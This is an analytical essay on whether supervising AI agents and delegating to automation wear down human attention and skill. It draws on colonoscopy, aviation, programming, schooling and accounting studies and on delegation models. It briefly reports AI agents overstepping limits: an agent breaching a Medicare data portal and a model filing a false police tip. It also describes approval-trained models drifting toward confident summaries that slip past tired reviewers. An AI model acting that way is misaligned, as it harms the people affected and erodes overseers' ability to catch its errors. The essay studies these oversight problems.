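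Agent users also have divided interests, unlike a plant operator, whose employer pays them to watch the plant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user is both a customer who wants the job finished and an inspector who has to grant permissions, check accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences. These roles conflict when, for example, a programmer wants a checkout page working by lunchtime, because each careful refusal delays it.

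Companies present the user as the safeguard. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any point. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to agents get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doubting what they read, which are the same habits they need to check an agent's work. As these habits weaken, people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent or has citations.

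Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of good work. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries and simplified plans because they are easy to skim. If developers train the next model on those approvals, it will produce more of the same, making careful review even less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever developers use approval to judge correctness but the two don't match.

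This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites supports some of these steps better than others. One cited study gives direct evidence of shortcuts. The experienced developers it observed supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence of boredom is largely self-reported. A study of brain activity examined people writing essays with a language model, not supervising an agent, and the classic out-of-the-loop research dealt with machines that did not write persuasive explanations of themselves. Applying these findings to agents is reasonable, but it relies on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

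Anthropic's test with planted commands comes closer to measuring the effect, but any decline it detected occurred within one session and might reverse after a night's sleep. Showing that supervision causes lasting damage would require studies that follow the same reviewers for months.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while using an agent means giving it authority to act and keeping track of its changing plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically than newcomers do but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have learned where their attention is useful.

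They partly accept a second objection, that better records and explanations would solve the problem. But they argue that users rarely study explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong action more convincing.

### What a check of the result can miss

Even attentive supervisors can fail if they look only at the result. Passi and Singh observed a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. It produced a tidy file, and its figures were within the permitted margin of error.

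The researchers found in the record of the run that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was right by luck. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with different flies.

Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they do not, something has already gone wrong. This check takes him seconds because he knows how flies walk, but it misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame, and the program will still run normally and the plot will look plausible.

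The team also argued about how much to tell an agent in advance. Detailed instructions would prevent some mistakes, but Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that they might "smuggle" in the solution. The test would then measure the scientists' planning more than the agent's ability. Sparse instructions exposed the agent's assumptions and left the scientists more to check. Ordinary users also choose between specifying the method beforehand and working out afterwards which method the agent used, and both take expertise.

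The fieldwork provides evidence that a correct-looking result can hide a wrong method. It does not show whether attention fades, because the team did not watch agents continuously and its members were experts whose job was to look for faults. It covers only a few cases from one laboratory, so it cannot establish how common such hidden errors are. Passi and Singh also say that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent. They did not measure this, but it agrees with the older research on automation.

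### When better reliability outweighs worse attention

A reliable agent can still be safer than an unreliable one, because if it makes far fewer mistakes, its supervisor can miss a larger share of them and still let less harm through. The number of harmful requests a reviewer approves in a day equals the number of requests, times the share that are harmful, times the share of harmful requests the reviewer misses. The table shows an invented example.

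| Requests a day | Share harmful | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests a day | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1% | 30% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 2 | 1.4 |

An attentive reviewer of the less reliable agent misses one harmful request every five days, and an inattentive one misses seven. If the agent is ten times as reliable, the inattentive reviewer misses only one a week. Even a reviewer who caught just 5 per cent of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, would miss slightly fewer than the attentive reviewer of the less reliable agent.

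The improvement has to be large, however. If attention falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer misses rises from 10 to 70 per cent, so the agent must make less than one-seventh as many for fewer to get through. If it made half as many, the inattentive reviewer would miss 0.7 a day, compared with the 0.2 that the attentive reviewer missed before.

With the more reliable agent, the inattentive reviewer reads more than 3,000 requests for each harmful one caught, which helps explain why attention falls. Few people would keep reading closely when they catch so little, and an organisation might reasonably ask them to stop and spend their time on the few requests that could do serious damage.

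Greater reliability can also lead people to use an agent more. If the better agent makes ten times as many requests, the inattentive reviewer is back to missing 1.4 a day, as the last row of the table shows. This assumes the reviewer can read all 2,000 requests, which may not be possible.

Harmful requests vary in how much damage they do, but a count of misses weights them all equally. Deleting a scratch file wastes a few minutes, while deleting a customer database may ruin a company. Developers may remove the common, minor errors first because they see them most often. If the remaining harmful requests do 43 per cent more damage on average than the old ones, the third row loses its advantage over the first. Even a low average can include a single irreversible disaster.

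The damage from a missed action also depends on how quickly someone discovers and reports it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". These cases show that people outside the company may have no chance to limit the damage for months. They don't show that a supervisor was watching and failed to notice, since companies can be slow to report what they already know.

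Average error rates also don't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 inattentive reviewers each supervise a copy of the more reliable agent. If the copies err independently, the reviewers approve about 140 harmful requests a day, spread across different users. If the copies share a flaw, every reviewer might receive the same harmful request on one day in five, and 700 would approve it. The daily average is still 140, but an organisation that can repair 140 separate mistakes may be unable to repair 700 at once. Reviewers can also miss the same requests. If two reviewers each catch 30 per cent of harmful requests independently, together they miss 49 per cent. If the same convincing summaries fool them both, they miss 70 per cent, the same as one reviewer would.

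## Whether automation erodes human skill

A lost skill takes longer to return than a reviewer's attention, which may recover overnight. The loss is also harder to notice, because people who use a tool every day seldom work without it. Researchers can detect it only by switching the tool off and comparing people's work with what they did before they had it. Beginners have no earlier work, so researchers must compare them with a group who learned without the tool.

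Few studies do either. Two of the most informative studies of experts both examine colonoscopy, and at first sight they contradict each other.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to study four Polish centres that installed an Olympus polyp detector at the end of 2021. From then on, as part of a randomised trial, the equipment automatically turned the detector on for some days and off for others.

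The researchers compared examinations done without the detector in two periods of about three months, one before it arrived and one after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The team told The Hospitalist that they had thought there might be a small effect, but were surprised by the size of the drop.

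The patients' age and sex do not explain the fall. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the result hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for both factors. But the centres also examined more patients in the second period, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the detector on. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds in the appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find.

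With the detector on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the later examinations (186 of 734). This was more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before it arrived, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Earlier randomised trials had suggested that such detectors raise the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own searching had become worse and the detector made up only part of the loss. If so, the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit, because their unaided doctors may also have declined through using AI. However, a change in the patients could also have lowered the later rates both with and without the detector, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

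Even if the detector did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the idea that the doctors' abilities drifted over time, because people this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when a detector was running. Doctors who have learned to let the detector's marker draw their gaze may still move their eyes less when it is off. That would harm patients examined without AI, but a habit of attention may recover much faster than a forgotten skill.

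The review *Augmentation or erosion?* seems right to class the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or a design open to confounding.

### A Norwegian study that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI device GI Genius at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, each working first without the device, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study.

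The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the device, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. None of the group's changes was statistically significant.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When researchers measured unaided work after the AI arrived | On days without AI, while the doctors were using it on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
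| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer, of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, adenoma or not |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Unadjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

A result that is not significant can still be compatible with a large change. The odds ratio in the last row is the odds of a detection after exposure to AI divided by the odds before, where the odds are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing. In Norway, the experienced doctors started with a detection rate of 28.3 per cent, which gives odds of 28.3 to 71.7, or 0.395. Multiplying these odds by the lower limit of the interval, 0.76, gives 0.300, or a detection rate of about 23 per cent. The upper limit, 1.12, gives about 31 per cent. The Norwegian data are therefore compatible with a fall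 of roughly five percentage points or a rise of more than two.

The Polish estimate of 0.70 is just outside the Norwegian interval, but the two intervals overlap. An odds ratio of 0.80, a fall of about four percentage points, fits both studies. The Norwegian study is fairly good evidence that these six doctors did not suffer a large, lasting decline, but much weaker evidence that they suffered no decline at all.

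The difference between the two results may also be real. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears once the AI is gone. Their experienced doctors performed the last-phase examinations an average of about four months after those with the device, which may be long enough to regain a habit of searching. The two studies also counted different things, so if doctors began to overlook more 3-millimetre adenomas, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian rate would not. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the detector arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062). That would fit a loss confined to less dangerous growths, although the study was too small to rule out a substantial change in the advanced ones.

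Another possibility is that the Norwegian experts never relied on GI Genius. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some of the endoscopists disliked its sound. If the experts ignored the tool, removing it would have had little effect on their performance. A fair test of deskilling needs participants who use the tool heavily, and nothing in the study suggests that its experienced doctors did.

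Neither study followed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of time. Pedersen and colleagues point out the same weakness in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after an AI detector was introduced. Improvement from three years of practice may have hidden a small loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order.

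### Which flying skills fade

Research on pilots gives a better idea of which parts of a job are vulnerable. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation.

In one set of trials, the 16 pilots steered by hand, some of the time without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, the group did well. During arrival and approach, errors in course, speed and altitude were not significantly related to the level of automation or to recent practice. A significant difference appeared only in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. There, pilots made speed errors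 on 12 of 32 assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

The researchers found that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks that computers normally handle than with steering. In one test, they secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults to see whether the pilots would recognise them. In another, the pilots had to navigate from radio beacons, and they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet. On arrivals where the computer navigated and the pilots only steered, they missed 5 of 48 in each hand-flown condition, by an average of less than 1,000 feet.

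These pilots retained fine control better than navigation, although Bainbridge had expected fine control to suffer first from disuse. The result does fit her other claim, that people lose quick access to knowledge they seldom recall. She was writing about operators of slow industrial processes, whose control skills may not be comparable to those of pilots.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure a decline directly. The amount of practice also differed between the two kinds of skill. Eleven pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but none practised beacon navigation, which all had learned. Hand-flying skills might have held up partly because pilots still practised them. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, avoided this difference in practice. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency,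 stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but lost a significant part of their cognitive skills.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Pilots who follow the computer's navigation in their heads may be practising navigation without touching the controls. But the study had 16 pilots, and easily distracted people may also be worse at navigating regardless of practice.

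All these pilots had learned to fly by hand. They had spent 73 per cent of their hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which leaves about 4,800 hours each in aircraft without one. Their manual flying skill may tell us little about a pilot who has never had those hours.

### Skills that beginners do not acquire

The clearest experiment on beginners comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers to learn Trio, a code library for programs that handle several tasks at once. None of them had used it before. The researchers randomly chose who could ask an AI assistant for help. According to AI Productivity, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window, and the other group could use web search and written documentation. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, then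 took a 14-question quiz.

Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not "17 percent lower" as news reports described it. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

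Participants' scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). But the researchers did not assign these ways of working. Engineers who ask why code works may be more curious or more able to begin with, so telling everyone to ask such questions might not bring them all up to 65 per cent.

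The participants already knew how to program and were new only to Trio. InfoQ describes most of them as junior, yet AI Productivity reports that 55 per cent had been programming for seven years or more. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured what they had learned in about half an hour. Someone who scored badly might well learn Trio during a month of using it at work. The study shows that a person can complete a task with AI and learn less than by doing it alone, but it doesn't show that a generation of programmers will fail to learn their trade.

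A longer experiment in schools found a similar effect and a way to avoid it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Some pupils had an ordinary chatbot, which would solve the problem for them. Others had a tutor version, which gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answer. A third group had neither. In the practice sessions, marks were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot than in the third group, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor.

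The pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without one. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have judged both chatbots a great success. The hints prevented the harm, but the tutor group's very large advantage in practice disappeared in the exam, where they did about as well as the pupils who had practised without AI.

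Skills learned with AI seem, in some cases, to last after the AI is removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with the Olympus detector and three who had trained without it. It covered each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others in 30.3 per cent. The doctors trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though the records of inspection time were incomplete. Orzeszko and colleagues think the detector's frequent alerts taught trainees to look closely. This is plausible, since an alert that appears while a trainee is looking at a polyp gives immediate feedback.

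The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Detection rates vary a lot between doctors. If the kind of training made no difference, the three best detectors would still all land in the AI-trained group one time in twenty by chance.

The Norwegian study also included seven less experienced doctors, who provide a second test. They found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before GI Genius, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. The final rate was higher than the first partly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 299 examinations in the first phase and only 56 in the last. The raw figures, which suggest that the group kept more than half of its gain, are therefore misleading. A statistical model that accounts for which doctor did each examination gives an odds ratio of 1.03 between the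 first and last phases, which is almost no change. Its interval, 0.79 to 1.34, is consistent with either learning or loss of skill.

These less experienced doctors did perform better while the device was on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found the same for trainees and less experienced doctors. The review's priority for future research is the effect on doctors' unaided work after training. Hospitals deciding how to train endoscopists therefore have good evidence about trainees' performance with the detector but very little about how they will later perform without it.

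### Seven years with an accounting program

The experiments above were too short to show what happens when an organisation uses a tool for years and then gives it up. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found such a case by accident while interviewing accountants about automation, and they describe it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The firm, in northern Europe, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies.

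One of its tasks was to account for fixed assets such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over several years, a practice called depreciation. In the firm's home country, the amount a company reports in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, and somebody has to track the difference. The rules change often, and accountants learn to apply them mainly through practice.

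In 2008 the firm introduced a program that did nearly all of this. The accountants entered the purchase price and the depreciation method, and the program produced a form that looked just like the tax office's own. It worked without fault. To preserve its expertise, the firm appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One recalled tuning out during the internal training because the software had already taken care of everything. The accountants sent the program's reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

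In 2015 senior managers decided to move all accounting to one central system, without realising how much the old program did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had kept up the expertise was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old program had done this automatically, and one accountant said they had not even known it had to be done. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to trace the errors and correct the reports. The accountants pleaded to have the automation back, but their managers refused because they thought accountants should be able to do this work themselves.

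The accountants then taught themselves by studying old client records that they could still open in the program and taking apart its spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated the figures. They also read tax law and consulted colleagues in other departments. The firm made training compulsory and had them write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm later tried again to automate some of the repetitive work, this time making sure the whole team understood it.

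In this case, one employee lost a skill and two others never fully acquired it. Sue, as the researchers call her, had long experience with fixed assets but later felt unsure how to do the work by hand. Amy and Mary had joined the department at about the time the program arrived, and they knew the standard cases but had never had to learn the difficult ones. To outsiders, all three looked like qualified accountants producing correct reports.

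The program gave the accountants correct reports for seven years, so their loss of skill went unnoticed, and the firm discovered its dependence only when it withdrew the program. The firm recovered the function, but only with outside consultants and more than a year of hard work.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, most of whom were recalling events from years before, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills in 2008. The new system also created more manual work, which would have annoyed even accountants who had lost none of their skills. The researchers chose this firm because something had gone wrong there. Other firms may have dropped similar programs without trouble, but a study of a firm chosen for its failure can't show how many.

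### The calculator objection

People have long lost skills to machines, and mostly they have been right not to mind. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gears, which few drivers of automatic cars miss. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something useful. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, and the same reasoning may apply to polyp detection and programming.

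A calculator is reliable and nearly always available, and its user can roughly check the answer by rounding the numbers. The objection is convincing for any tool with these three properties. The accounting program was reliable, but it became unavailable when the managers retired it. Long before that, the accountants had become unable to check its reports because they no longer knew what a correct report should contain.

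A polyp detector is less reliable, since it misses some polyps, and its results can be only partly checked. A doctor can inspect any spot it marks, and a laboratory can examine whatever the doctor removes. But when both the doctor and the detector miss a polyp, nothing during the procedure reveals the mistake. The ability to search unmarked bowel therefore matters more than any skill the detector's marks would prompt the doctor to use. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who responded to the Polish study, similarly argue for protecting the skills doctors need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

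If the detector did cause the Polish doctors' unaided rate to fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a clinic's rate would drop on examinations without the detector and might rise on those with it. The table shows how often the detector would have to be available for the clinic's overall rate to return to 28.4 per cent.

| Assumed rate with the detector on | Where the figure comes from | Share of examinations that need the detector |
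|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | The 8.1 points found in earlier trials, added to the old unaided rate | 43% |
| 30.5% | The same 8.1 points, added to the new unaided rate | 74% |
| 25.3% | The rate in the Polish study itself | Impossible, even at 100% |

If the detector is as good as the first row assumes, a clinic is better off with it even if its doctors lose skill and the machine is out of order half the time. On the Polish study's figures, the clinic would be better off if it had never bought one. The argument about deskilling therefore depends heavily on how much the detector helps, which is still disputed. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried GI Genius for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. The calculation also treats every adenoma as equally important, although a small one that a doctor misses may never become dangerous.

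Programmers are most at risk of losing the ability to check the AI's work. According to Techzine, the engineers who learned Trio with AI fell behind particularly in debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong, which is also the skill they would need to check AI-written code. Someone who has forgotten long division can still notice by rounding that an answer is ten times too large, but an engineer who never learned to debug has no comparable shortcut when a program runs and gives the wrong result.

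These studies all tested tools that are old by late-2026 standards. The rule-based accounting program dates from 2008, the Polish detector from 2021, and the chatbots in the two learning experiments from 2023 and 2024. None examined an agent that carries out an entire task while its user does something else. The engineers who let GPT-4o write their code worked most like today's agent users, and they learned the least.

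## How reliance and skill loss can reinforce each other

Delegating work reduces practice, which lowers skill and makes delegating more attractive the next time. If one of the engineers who let GPT-4o write their Trio code had to use the library again a month later, they would probably hand over even more of the work, because they learned little the first time, and would learn little again. The loop can also run the other way, when an engineer solves a few problems alone, gets better at them, gains less from the assistant, and so has more reason to keep practising.

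Reliance and skill loss can reinforce each other even when each decision is reasonable. An engineer compares the AI assistant's code with their own and picks the better one. That comparison leaves out the harm from losing skill, which comes later, when they have to work without the assistant.

The studies of doctors, pupils and pilots test one part of the loop, whether less practice lowers skill. There is much less evidence that lower skill leads people to delegate more, because researchers would have to measure skill and delegation repeatedly in the same people. One example is the accountants who pleaded with their managers to bring back the program that had weakened their skills. Because data are limited, several research groups have used mathematical models to work out what would happen if every part of the loop were real.

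### A model of one person

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider somebody who faces a long series of similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. The person's skill, θ (theta), runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work without help. The share of tasks they delegate, p, also runs from 0 to 1. Three other numbers stay fixed. The AI's skill on the same scale is θₐ. Δ (delta) is how strongly skill decays through delegation, compared with how strongly it grows through practice. κ (kappa) is how quickly the person adjusts their delegation. Two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change over time:

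dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which is large when the person does most tasks alone and still has much to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with the person's current skill. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

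The second equation compares the person's loss with the AI's, where loss is the squared distance from perfect work. A person with a skill of 0.6 has a loss of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Delegation rises when the person's loss is larger than the AI's and falls when it is smaller.

If an employer fixes the share of tasks delegated at p, only the first equation applies. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting balance, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). An expert and a near-beginner who delegate the same share both end up at this level. With Δ = 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, somebody who delegates 30 per cent of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and somebody who delegates 80 per cent with 0.11.

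The outcome is different when people choose how much to delegate. Take two people with a skill of 0.5 and an AI that is exactly as good. The first delegates 30 per cent of tasks, so their skill starts to rise towards 0.54. They overtake the AI, delegate less, practise more and eventually reach full skill. The second delegates 40 per cent, so their skill starts to fall towards 0.43. They drop behind the AI, delegate more, and end up delegating everything with no skill left. Both results are stable against small disturbances. The same AI therefore leads to opposite results depending on where people start, which is known as path dependence.

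### Why a better AI makes low skill more likely

A saddle point, an equilibrium that almost any disturbance upsets, lies between the two outcomes. Only starting points on a single curve lead to it, and this curve is the boundary between the outcomes. People who start above the curve, with more delegation, end up with low skill. The curve rises with skill, so an amount of delegation that would not harm an expert can put a beginner above it.

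At the saddle point, the person's skill equals the AI's and delegation is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). A person could permanently delegate this share of tasks and their skill would still settle at the AI's level. The table lists this share for Δ = 2 and shows how one person fares across four versions of the AI.

| AI's skill | Delegation at the saddle point | Where somebody with skill 0.5 who delegates 30% ends up |
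|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | No skill, full delegation |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | No skill, full delegation |

With a better AI, more starting points lead to low skill, for two reasons. More people are worse than the AI, so more people increase how much they delegate. Those who want to stay ahead of it also need more practice, since they can delegate only about a ninth of the work if they are to keep their skill above 0.8, compared with a third to keep it above 0.5.

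The person in the third row would see no sign of trouble at first. Their skill rises a little, then falls as they delegate more. Their work improves because the AI's loss is 0.04, while theirs was 0.25 when they started. Their own loss eventually gets close to 1, but this becomes visible only when the AI is unavailable.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI and delegates some tasks to it will eventually do worse with its help than if they had never used it. The better the AI, the longer this can take to show. By their equation, a person practising alone from a skill of 0.4 needs about seven times as long to reach 0.8 as to reach 0.5.

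This proof assumes that people who practise alone approach perfection while the AI always stays below it. That assumption is becoming less realistic. If an AI outperforms the best experts, its users may never do worse than people who work alone, as long as they still have the AI. Their loss of skill then matters only when the AI is unavailable or they need to check its work.

The model also assumes that people judge the two kinds of work correctly. Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption in one variant and find that overestimating the AI enlarges the low-skill region, while underestimating the AI shrinks it. Doctors may overestimate a polyp detector because some of its misses go unnoticed.

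Huang and Vishnoi also find two stable outcomes when they change the loss formula, give the person several skills, or make the AI's results depend on the user's ability. They support most of these variants with simulations or partial analysis instead of full proofs. Each variant keeps the same loop, so they show that the result does not depend on one choice of formula. The variants cannot show that people behave this way, and Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as a study of possible patterns, not a calibrated account of human behaviour.

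### A model of a population

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply a similar idea to whole populations and draw much bolder conclusions. They write H for human capability, D for the share of tasks people delegate and K for the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves. The second equation adds social pressure, where D̄ is the average delegation in the population and δ is how strongly it influences each person. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all capability start learning again.

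Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at various levels of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 for K = 0.85, 0.16 for K = 0.90 and 0.05 for K = 0.95. They call 0.85 the critical threshold because capability falls most steeply near it. Their paper's title refers to an ecological result in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

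But the equations have no threshold at 0.85. In them, the state of full capability and no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1. In Park and colleagues' diagram of the equations, people who start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of tasks keep nearly all their capability at every K below 1. The simulated people started at about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than most of them. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to chance variation that pushes people across the boundary, but the starting point probably matters too. They report that the threshold stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the speeds of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks the AI can do. A more skilled population might not lose its skills until K is much higher.

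### How hard it is to get back

Park and colleagues' own equation doesn't support their claims that the low-skill state is nearly irreversible and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They state that people with no capability would need about 2,000 steps to reach 0.5 after giving up AI completely. Solving the first equation with their values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps, and elsewhere in the paper they give a recovery time of 77.8. They seem to have calculated the 2,000 steps as if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start, but in the equation it speeds up as capability returns.

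Losing the skill takes about as long. With full delegation and β at 0.05, in the middle of the tested range, capability takes 78 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

In these equations, people stay trapped as long as the AI is available and better than they are, because they have a reason to delegate again before they have relearned much. The accounting firm escaped because its managers refused to bring the program back.

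Park and colleagues also simulated rules that require people to do some tasks unaided. With K at 0.9, final capability was 0.159 without such a rule, 0.305 when people did 20 per cent of tasks themselves, and 0.528 when they did 40 per cent. The 20 per cent rule left people with nearly twice as much capability as no rule, but still less than two-fifths of what they started with. In another set of simulations, capability rose from 0.127 to 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, because the outages forced people to practise. These figures exclude any damage the outages would cause.

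The benefit of practice depends on Δ, the rate at which people forget divided by the rate at which they learn. In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation, somebody who does a fifth of the tasks alone ends with a skill of 0.11 if Δ is 2, but 0.71 if Δ is 0.1. Nobody has measured Δ for any profession, so employers can't use either model to work out how much practice is enough.

### How well the population model fits the data

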